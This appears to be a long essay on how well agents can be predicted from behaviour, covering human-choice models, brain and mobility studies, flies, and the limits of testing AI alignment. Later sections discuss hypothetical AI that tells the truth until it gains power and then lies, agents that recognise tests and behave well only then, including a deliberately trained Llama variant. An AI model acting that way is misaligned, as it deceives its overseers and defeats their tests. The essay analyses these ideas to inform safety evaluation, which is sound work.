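A later test found less transfer to new experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller language models on the millions of human choices in Psych-101. On familiar experiments, some with under a billion parameters matched a reproduction of the seventy-billion-parameter Centaur, and all fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices. On 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without that training, which was larger than the other eleven.

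### Shortcuts

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts well without using the content of the experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the dataset may contribute to its success. For example, people often repeat their last choice, and a program could use this habit to predict choices in a bandit task without representing how the task works.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur mostly didn't answer "J". It still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks, though less well than with the original text. When they deleted everything except the list of past choices, it still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four. They concluded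 that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues.

The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur was meant to predict what the participants would do, and they still pressed other keys in the text. A sensible human reader would also conclude that they were not following the instruction and stop expecting "J".

Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the test, using eight of their models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when part of the text is missing:

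R = (ln k − score with text missing) / (ln k − score with full text).

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for giving them all the same probability. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Without the instructions, R was still 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding. Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a list of the options and replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. So these models use the content of the experiments, at least on average, and past choices alone are not enough to predict well.

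### Predicting a person and behaving like one

A model can predict each of a person's choices quite well and still behave unlike any person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds, and another pays out more often for the next 50. A participant chooses the first machine 55 times, notices the change and chooses the second 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule plays the game itself, starting with the first machine, it never switches, because it only repeats its own previous choice.

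Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game itself, basing each choice on its own earlier choices and their results. It adapted only weakly when the payouts changed, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted more like a person. They also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, in which players have to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

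Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable result with a different bandit game, in which players have either one free choice or six. They found that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people do, and that it won 54.1 points on average while people won 52.8. Namazova and colleagues ran the same game and looked at how choices changed from round to round. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they have time to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this pattern. Both groups could be right about the averages, but they disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

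Even a perfect imitation of people's choices would not show how people make them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They argue that a theory of memory should rule out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict people with such memories, given the data. Oh and Gobet agree that predicting choices does not explain them.

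A predictor such as Centaur can help people find an explanation even if it offers none itself. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Another language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues then changed the rule to weigh both considerations together. The new rule fitted the data about as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

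Centaur is close to a pure input-output model, so its success doesn't support step 2 of the four-step argument. The new rule predicts about as well as Centaur does, and it describes people who compare products and weigh advice.

### Decisions in the brain

Brain scans might reveal a choice before a person makes it. In *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), people in a scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Up to about ten seconds before they became aware of deciding, their brain activity predicted which button they would press. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

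This is a surprisingly long lead, but the accuracy is low. The early activity might reflect only a leaning that people often go against. Aaronson's machine would have to predict every decision in Alice's life, not just a choice between two buttons, and with much higher accuracy.

In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues predicted *when* people would move and let them see the prediction. Participants could press a foot pedal at any time while a light was green. A computer monitored them for the electrical brain activity that tends to come before a voluntary movement, and turned the light red when it detected it. Participants then had to stop. They usually could if the light changed more than about a fifth of a second before the movement began, but not if it changed later.

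The red light is an embedded prediction, like a colleague's remark about the soup. The person can respond to it and make it false, but only if it arrives early enough.

### Where people will be

People look far more predictable in location records from mobile phones. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a 2010 study by Song and colleagues of the movements of 45,000 phone users. They estimated that an ideal method could correctly predict a typical person's next recorded location about 93 per cent of the time. The figure was much the same for people who travelled widely as for those with a range of about ten kilometres.

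This is an estimate of the highest possible score, and no program had actually achieved it. Song and colleagues first measured how irregular each person's record was, taking into account the order of the visits. This gives an entropy S, the average uncertainty about the next location, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the person visits n places, the highest possible success rate Π is the solution of

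S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(n − 1),

where H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right, and the other term allows for not knowing which of the remaining places is correct if it's wrong. For example, if someone visits 50 places and S is 0.8 bits, Π is about 0.93.

Much of the success in predicting people's locations comes from people staying where they are. Suppose someone spends fourteen hours a day at home and ten at work, and a phone records their location every hour. They change places only twice a day, so guessing that they are where they were an hour ago is right 22 times out of 24, or 92 per cent of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) makes this criticism and estimates a predictability limit of about 71 per cent, using a method that gives less credit for staying put.

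Other estimates of the limit on predicting people's movements also differ. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) found a limit of 81 to 85 per cent using a method that considered which places a person could reach next. The limit for people in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake was still as high as 85 per cent. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) found a typical limit of only about 40 per cent for one service on which users post the places they visit.

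All these limits assume that the predictor knows only where a person has been. A predictor who could also read the person's diary might do better, so the limits don't show that the remaining movements are unpredictable in principle.

### Single lives

Predicting how someone's life will go is much harder. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. For half of the families, they could also see six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family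 had faced eviction. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

The contest scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions) / (total squared error of guessing the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the training-data average for every family scores 0. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every family, and a score of 0.05 means it was under 3 per cent smaller.

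Salganik and colleagues also tried a simple statistical model with four pieces of information: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome (or something close to it) when the child was nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many entries were less accurate.

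The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all of them failed on the same families, usually those furthest from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades and families who had been evicted. A cleverer method would therefore probably not have helped much with the same data.

More than 750 published articles had used data from this study, so Salganik and colleagues ask how well researchers understand these families. Researchers may understand them less than they thought. Or perhaps understanding doesn't require prediction, since a researcher can describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to say how rich any one person will be. It may also be that what researchers know is correct but they still need a theory of why lives are hard to predict, like the one meteorologists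 have for the weather.

Centaur's task was easier than the contest's. It predicted the next choice in a short, controlled experiment, given the person's choices up to that point. The contest covered six years of ordinary life, in which a parent might fall ill or an employer might close, and nobody had recorded those events. Aaronson said that a psychology as accurate as astronomy would refute his proposal. None of these results comes close to that accuracy, but the failed predictions don't support his proposal either, because ordinary missing information could explain them.

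### Matching pennies

Some agents are hard to predict because they try to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then show their coins. The guesser wins if the coins match, and the hider wins if they differ.

Suppose the hider shows heads with probability p in each round and the guesser knows p. The guesser should always pick the likelier side, which leaves the hider with a chance of winning equal to

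the smaller of p and 1 − p.

A hider who shows heads 70 per cent of the time will win only 30 per cent of the rounds. The best value for p is one half, which gives the hider an even chance. The order must also be random. A hider who alternates heads and tails shows each side half the time, but a good guesser will soon win every round.

A hider who chooses by tossing a coin can tell the guesser so without doing any worse. Tossing the coin also ends the kind of contest that Lewis and Richardson described, in which each side tries to out-calculate the other, because the guesser has nothing to calculate. Someone who takes the intentional stance, knowing that the hider is clever and wants to win, can predict this strategy but not the individual choices. They can also correctly predict that their guesses about single moves in this game will be no better than chance.

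A hider who randomises can't take advantage of a guesser's mistakes. If the guesser nearly always says "heads", the hider should nearly always show tails. An intelligent hider will therefore try to outguess weak opponents and randomise against strong ones.

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between left and right while a computer tried to predict their choices. A rat got a reward only when the computer guessed wrong. The rats used the results of earlier rounds to outguess weaker programs, but when a program was too strong to beat this way, they largely stopped using past results and chose almost at random. Tervo and colleagues found that chemical signals to a region at the front of the brain controlled this change.

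People may be too quick to choose randomly. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* analyses a game between a "fox" and a "rabbit", in which players tended to choose more randomly after losing. Those who did this most were less successful. But the paper describes random choice as a safe default, because it makes a player harder for a strong opponent to predict.

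### Fruit flies

A fly's turns may be irregular because its surroundings keep changing or because its brain produces irregular turns by itself. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued 13 fruit flies to small hooks, so that the flies could beat their wings but not go anywhere, and put each one inside a blank white cylinder to remove changes in its surroundings. They measured each fly's attempts to turn for half an hour. Two more groups of 13 flew in patterned cylinders that rotated in response to the fly's movements.

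The flies in the blank cylinders kept trying to turn, at irregular intervals. Long intervals were too common for the turns to have come from simple random noise, which would have spaced them like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The order of the intervals also mattered, since shuffling them destroyed part of the pattern. The turning was easier to forecast with equations in which small differences can grow. Maye and colleagues concluded that a largely deterministic but unstable process in the fly's brain helps produce the turns, along with some noise.

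Some researchers think evolution may have favoured variability in animals' behaviour because other animals exploit predictable ones. A male house fly can follow a female's turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds, so she would be easy to catch if he could also predict them.

Maye and colleagues say that flies are more than input-output systems. This is right if "input" means only what the fly can currently see. But a complete model could also use the fly's earlier turns, as the researchers' own forecasts did. Their experiment still makes long-range forecasts look very difficult.

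Flies can also be much easier to predict when they have something to look at. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single number calculated from what a freely flying fly sees could explain 93 per cent of its turning decisions. This fits Simon's suggestion that an ant's path is complicated because the beach is. According to Maye and colleagues, though, some of the complexity in a fly's behaviour comes from the fly itself, even in simple surroundings.

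Groups of flies are easier to predict than single flies. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, gave fruit flies a choice between a bright passage and a dark one, and about 70 per cent took the bright one. Guessing "bright" for every fly would therefore be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. But if 1,000 flies each have a 70 per cent chance of taking the bright passage, independently of each other, then between 670 and 730 of them will take it about 95 per cent of the time. Insurers rely on the same effect to predict their total claims without knowing which drivers will crash.

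### Running a copy

Anyone with an exact copy of a computer program can predict what the program will do by giving the copy the same input and watching the result. This method is not available for flies or people.

The copy also needs the same random numbers. Namazova and colleagues made an artificial participant for their bandit game from a few lines of mathematics. It starts by valuing each bandit at 0.5. After each payout r, which is 1 or 0, it updates the value V of the bandit it has just tried:

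new V = V + 0.5 (r − V).

It then chooses the first bandit with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.5(V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose it tries the first bandit and wins. V<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.75 and V<sub>2</sub> stays at 0.5, so it will choose the first bandit again with a probability of about 65 per cent. Someone who knows the whole program can't predict its choice more accurately than this without its random numbers. Computers usually generate these by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed, so a copy of the program with the same seed will make exactly the same choices.

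Language models also generate text partly at random, and the same method works for them in principle. In practice, the company that owns a model may not share it, and large computers can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the output. An AI agent that browses the web or negotiates with people is even harder to predict, because to know what it will do next week, we would have to know what it will read and what the other people will say.

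Running a copy also explains very little. If the copy deletes a file, we can expect the original to do so too, but we still don't know why. We would have to run the copy again for each new situation, even to learn whether it would delete the same file under another name. Eagle's complaint that this is prediction by cheating has some merit, though a copy may be enough for someone who only wants to protect the file.

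Without a copy of a system, we have to predict it from what we know about similar systems, and knowledge of people may not help us predict artificial agents. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which players of simple economic games had to predict the strategies of either other people or an artificial agent with matching overall statistics. In the role of a player, Centaur predicted people correctly 64 per cent of the time but the artificial agent only 35 per cent of the time. Human players had shown a similar gap.

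Success on familiar tasks can also be a poor guide to how well a program will do on new ones. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models, all trained in the same way, scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on the 18 new ones. The number of parameters helped to explain the wider spread on new experiments. Among models trained on Psych-101, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters improved the score on familiar experiments by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the family of models, and on new experiments by 0.10 to 0.17.

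## What behaviour alone can reveal about an agent

Eight of Oh and Gobet's models predicted people's behaviour almost equally well in familiar experiments, but some did better than others in new ones. Nobody could have told from the familiar results alone which model would do best. The same difficulty arises with any agent whose internal workings nobody can inspect, because different agents could have produced the same record of behaviour. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

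### Two rules with one record

Suppose a program has answered every question truthfully so far. It might be following either of these rules, where q is a question, t is the time when somebody asks it and T is a date in the future:

f(q, t) = the true answer to q

g(q, t) = the true answer to q if t is before T, and a lie otherwise.

Until T, the two rules give the same answer to every question, so asking more questions before then can't show which one the program is following. At T, we can find out whether it was following this version of g, but we still can't rule out another version with a later date.

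The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous as the "new riddle of induction". He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a future date T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after T to be green. Goodman argued that we can't call "green" simpler just because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, since that depends on the language. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

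Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that we have to settle how complex a hypothesis is at the same time as we settle what counts as a direct measurement. This seems to help with emeralds, because we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue.

A program that follows g needs some way to detect that T has arrived, such as the computer's clock or a date in the text it reads, while a program that follows f doesn't. The two programs must therefore differ internally even before T, although the difference doesn't affect their answers until then.

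### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks this problem makes it impossible to know that a language model is safe. Arvan (2025), in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises an argument from his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model can meet an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can observe it in only a finite number of them.
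2. For any rule that fits everything they have observed, infinitely many other rules fit equally well and differ in some situation they haven't observed.
3. Infinitely many of these other rules are misaligned, meaning that a model following them would at some point act against human values.
4. Studying the model's internal workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a limited range of situations.
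5. So nobody can reliably establish that a model has learned the intended rule until it is too late.

His example of a misaligned rule is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but the argument works as well with a later one. He also points out that no safety test has shown how a model would behave with real power over humanity, because no model has had it.

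The first two steps are right in substance. If a model can read only a certain amount of text, the number of possible prompts is finite, as the calculation about Block's machine showed, but nobody could try them all. The difficulty is in getting from these two steps to the conclusion.

### Would it forbid all induction?

If this argument works, it seems to count against everything we learn from experience. Aspirin might relieve headaches only until 2030. Engineers can't test a bridge in every wind and with every combination of lorries. A friend who orders lentil soup every day might be following a rule to do so only until next Tuesday. We ignore these possibilities, and it would be strange to say that because of them we know nothing about aspirin, bridges or friends.

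Arvan's side replies that simplicity, though a good guide to nature, is a poor guide to systems that learn. Aspirin, for example, does not respond to what people hope to find out about it. But training can have complicated and unintended results, and the trained system may behave differently as its circumstances change. Arvan adds that language models learn to reason strategically, and that hiding a misaligned goal is a good strategy for achieving it.

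This reply has some merit, and we already treat people in a similar way. An employer knows that someone on probation may be punctual only until the job is permanent, but doesn't worry that they are following the rule "be punctual until 4 March", because only probation gives them a reason to behave well for a while. The reply shifts the argument from how many rules are possible to which ones an agent would have a motive to follow, and only those few are worth worrying about. It also lets us use evidence, since the employer could ask whether the employee stayed punctual after probation ended in their last job.

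Arvan's own recommendation also depends on induction. He concludes that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But our evidence that deterrence works on people is also a finite record, consistent with infinitely many rules under which everyone stops fearing the police next year. If he can dismiss those rules as far-fetched, AI researchers can dismiss some of the rules that fit an AI's past behaviour.

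### Does counting rules tell us how likely they are?

Arvan's further claim that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment doesn't follow from the much greater number of misaligned rules, because a hypothesis can be probable even if it has infinitely many rivals. As an illustration, suppose we give f a probability of 1/2, the rule that switches to lying within a year 1/4, the rule that switches in the second year 1/8, and so on. The rivals' probabilities add up to only 1/2. If the program tells the truth for a year, the probability of f rises to 2/3, and after ten years of truth-telling it is about 0.999.

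We can get a probability from a count only by assuming that each possibility is equally likely, an assumption that depends on what we choose to count. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

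- If we choose the two ends of the line at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the middle of the line at random from all the points inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no answer until somebody explains how the line is chosen. Similarly, we can't say how likely a trained system is to have a certain goal without considering how training selects it.

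One commenter objected that almost any way of picking minds at random would make friendly ones very rare. The post's author replied with an analogy. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but mice have legs because evolution doesn't pick DNA at random. The author added that we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that favours friendly AI in the same way. The analogy therefore answers the objection but doesn't show that friendly AI is likely.

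Training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit its examples either. Suppose a neural network learns to add numbers below 10,000 from about 1,000 worked examples. There are 100 million possible questions, so the number of rules that fit all the examples and get nearly everything else wrong has more than 400 million digits. A random choice among the rules that fit would almost certainly be one of those, but networks can learn to add pairs of numbers they have never seen.

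*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) offers an explanation. It studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions of this kind, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The paper filled a network with random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function each set of parameters produced. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. If K is the complexity of a function, meaning roughly the length of its shortest description, then

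number of functions with complexity K ≈ 2<sup>K</sup>

probability of each one ≈ 2<sup>−K</sup>.

There are about a thousand times as many functions with a complexity of 20 as with a complexity of 10, but each is about a thousand times less likely. The two effects roughly cancel out, so the greater number of complex functions doesn't make them more likely as a group.

This evidence comes from small networks, and the bias was weaker when the random parameters came from a much wider range. The bias also helped less when the function the network had to learn was complex. Moreover, a simple rule can be wrong. A preference for simple rules counts against an arbitrary switch date, but we can't use it to work out whether the employee who always agrees with the boss wants to give good advice or to be liked, because neither goal is obviously simpler.

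### Predicting an agent with nothing to hide

Prediction can fail even if an agent is rational, keeps the same goal and isn't hiding anything. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well someone who has watched such an agent in one environment can predict it in another. They make these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a world model, here a set of cause-and-effect rules that gives the probable results of each decision. This is a way of describing its behaviour and implies nothing about how it really works.
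- It chooses whatever gives the highest expected value of a quantity Y, which lies between 0 and 1, according to that model.
- It is "grounded" in the first environment, which means that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there.
- The observer has a record of decisions and results from the first environment, including the values of Y, but can't see the model.

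The environment then changes, and the agent is told about the change. To predict whether it will choose A or B, the observer needs to know its preference gap:

Δ = (expected Y from B) − (expected Y from A).

Both expectations come from the agent's own model of the changed environment. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers B. The observer can't see this model, so they work out the lowest and highest values Δ could have across all models that fit the record. If even the lowest value is positive, the agent won't choose A.

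Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. A chess player who can be sure that an opponent won't give away the queen has a weak prediction. A weak prediction may still be useful, because ruling out a dangerous action is sometimes enough for safety.

### One record, two treatments

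Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Y is 1 if the patient gets better and 0 if not. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell from the outside who belongs to which. The table gives two world models that the AI might have:

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | What works in the first environment (both models) | What works once everyone's blood pressure is good: model 1 | What works once everyone's blood pressure is good: model 2 |
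|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

In the first environment, A works for two of the five types and B works for three. The AI will therefore prefer B whichever model it has, so the two models fit the record equally well.

Suppose the patients also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Under model 1, A will work for one type and B for four, so the AI will choose B. Under model 2, A will work for four types and B for two, so the AI will choose A. An observer who knows only the record can't tell which it will choose.

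The limits on Δ follow from the same table. Types 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. B works for both and A for only one, which puts B ahead by 0.2. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and the observer has never seen them with good blood pressure. B might work for all of them and A for none, or the other way round. So Δ lies between

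0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In general, if Z = 1 means good blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P<sub>B</sub>(Y = 1, Z = 1) − P<sub>A</sub>(Y = 1, Z = 1) > 1 − P<sub>A</sub>(Z = 1).

The left side is B's known lead, and the right side is the share of patients who could overturn it. For example, if B's lead was 0.25 and 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure from the start, the right side would be only 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

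### How much the assumptions matter

More evidence can make the agent easier to predict. If the AI has also learned the correct results in other environments, such as a trial in which some patients took the second drug, fewer models fit and the range for Δ can shrink. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, Δ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, however long the record is.

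The limits also widen if the AI is less than ideal. When Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to be slightly wrong, the lowest possible value of Δ fell from −0.4 to about −0.55. For an AI that pursues its own idea of recovery, which agrees with the real one in at least 90 per cent of the cases where patients get better, they could guarantee only that Δ was at least −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the one measured, the lower limit falls to −1. Arvan's imaginary liar is an agent of this last kind, because its real goal may be unrelated to the truthful answers it has given.

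Some of an agent's beliefs are hard to infer from its behaviour even if it never leaves the first environment. One example is whether an AI believes that a patient would have done just as well had they belonged to another ethnic group. Nobody can observe the same patient in both groups. Bellot and colleagues prove that the difference the AI believes ethnicity would make could lie anywhere in a range one point wide, where one point is the difference between certain failure and certain success. The range always includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the AI meant to be unfair by this standard. The range is also too wide for behaviour to prove that the AI is close to fair.

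These results are compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that an observer can recover an agent's world model from its choices. In that theorem, the observer can set the agent many different goals and recovers only the probabilities of the environment as it is. Here, the observer has to work out what the agent expects after someone changes how the environment works.

The limits are also guarantees rather than best guesses, because they allow for every model that fits the record, including ones a doctor would find very odd. A doctor who knew how treatment A works might doubt that good blood pressure could make it start working for types 2 and 5, as model 2 requires, and so might bet that the AI will choose B. That bet could be sensible, but it would rely on medical knowledge as well as the AI's behaviour.

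### Agents that recognise a test

A driver may slow down whenever he sees a speed camera. The police can learn how he drives near visible cameras from a thousand of their photographs, and another thousand would add very little. They would learn more from a hidden camera, which would record how he drives when he sees no camera.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this problem in AI systems. An agent is "evaluation-aware" in the paper's sense if its behaviour depends on anything that is correlated with being tested. It doesn't have to form the thought "this is a test". The main theorem makes three assumptions:

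1. The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on signs of a test.
3. Two of the possible agents behave identically in all the tests and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no result from these tests can distinguish those two agents. The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the argument as a universal impossibility result, and accepts that tests can find faults and measure how reliable a system is in the situations they cover. Passing the tests only places an agent in the class of agents that would pass them. The important practical question is whether training ever produces the bad members of that class.

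Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to produce a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, that followed its instructions perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of a test, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing less directly. This shows that such a model is easy to make deliberately, but not that models often become like this by accident.

A simpler example in the paper shows how an agent can pass its tests and still fail in ordinary use by accident. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in ordinary use do. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. A second, with no intent to deceive, has learned to find its way by the guardrails and blunders without them. A third treats missing guardrails as a sign that it can take a dangerous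 shortcut. All three can pass every test.

When an agent can recognise tests, its good results are less informative but not worthless. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent would misbehave in ordinary use, and we have a test that 80 per cent of such agents fail and all other agents pass. A pass lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. But if bad agents recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do, only 8 per cent of them fail. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent, though a failure still shows that the agent is bad.

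Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently an agent can behave in tests and in use:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which setting it is in. In the lava example, if tests and ordinary use are equally common and the guardrails are the only clue, I is about 0.22 in natural units, so V is at most about 0.66. The true maximum is 0.5, because half of the ordinary layouts look like tests. If the agent can't distinguish the two settings from its observations, I is zero and it must behave the same way in both.

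Testers can therefore get better evidence by making tests look like ordinary use, for example by removing the guardrails from half of the test layouts. This is much harder in Arvan's example, because testers would have to convince a model that it had real power over humanity. A model clever enough to wait for that opportunity might also be clever enough to doubt that it was real. If it always suspected a test, it might always behave well, but it would be unwise to depend on this.

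### Can anyone certify an agent?

People who want to be sure about an agent might hope for a mathematical guarantee instead of a good test record. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties when the range of possible situations is open-ended:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned one.
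- **Tractability:** the time it takes doesn't grow too fast as systems get larger.

Any two are possible. A procedure that certifies everything is complete and fast, for instance, but not sound.

The argument assumes that the systems to be certified can vary widely. It also assumes that alignment depends on behaviour in all situations, so that for any finite set of tests, an aligned and a misaligned system could give the same results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a strict definition of this kind, under which a single violation makes a system misaligned, even if it occurs far outside the range anyone has tested.

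The first of Agarwal's two separate reasons for the conclusion concerns calculation. For a common type of neural network, checking whether every possible input gives an acceptable output belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For systems that can run any program, a result related to Turing's proof about the halting problem rules out any general method. Agarwal notes that this second result doesn't strictly apply to the language models in use, because they have limited memory.

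As with the halting problem, the results show that no single method can certify every system, but any particular system may still be possible to certify. Agarwal's own example of successful certification is a program that sorts lists. We can prove that it will sort every list correctly, even though there are infinitely many lists to test.

A finite number of questions may also fail to distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones. Suppose a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if x is greater than some threshold θ, and we count it as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they give the same answers unless a tester asks about a number between 0.04 and 0.06. After n questions, there is always a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide that contains none of the numbers tested. If 0.05 lies in the middle of that gap, a cautious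 tester has to reject every aligned system whose threshold is in the gap, because its answers match those of misaligned systems with thresholds in the other half.

This calculation assumes that the boundary falls in the worst possible place for the questions the tester has already chosen. A tester who knew in advance that the boundary was 0.05 could ask about 0.05. If the answer was "yes", θ would be below 0.05 and the system would be aligned. That one question would settle every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. The general point still holds, because nobody knows which questions are critical for a language model. But the example also shows that we can avoid a lot of testing if we know what form a system's rule takes.

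Weaker guarantees are still possible, such as certifying a system for a limited range of situations. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square, then checked whole regions of the square at once by tracking the range of possible values through each layer. This method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above.

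Another approach is to accept a small risk of error. An agent that fails in one ordinary situation out of 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests. An agent that passes them all therefore probably fails less than once in 1,000 situations. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million tests. The tests have to be a fair sample of ordinary use, and the agent has to behave the same way in both.

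Those test counts apply to someone who can only ask the system questions. In Agarwal's threshold example, someone who could open the system and read θ wouldn't need to ask any.

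## Looking inside an agent, and asking it

Agarwal's threshold system stores its whole rule in one number, so reading that number can reveal what thousands of questions might not. Anyone with a copy of a language model can read its numbers too, but there are billions of them, and nobody can identify the one that makes it tell the truth. Arvan thinks looking inside wouldn't help anyway, because that evidence also comes from a limited range of situations. We can also ask the agent what it is doing and why, as we do with people.

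### More steps than anyone can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term "epistemic opacity" for a common problem with computers. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, gives a practical version, in which a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps in time. The same process can therefore be opaque to a minister and clear to an engineer.

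Some processes are opaque to everyone. A typical language model with 100 billion parameters does at least 100 billion multiplications for each word it produces. A person checking one multiplication per second, without stopping, would need more than 3,000 years to check the multiplications for a single word.

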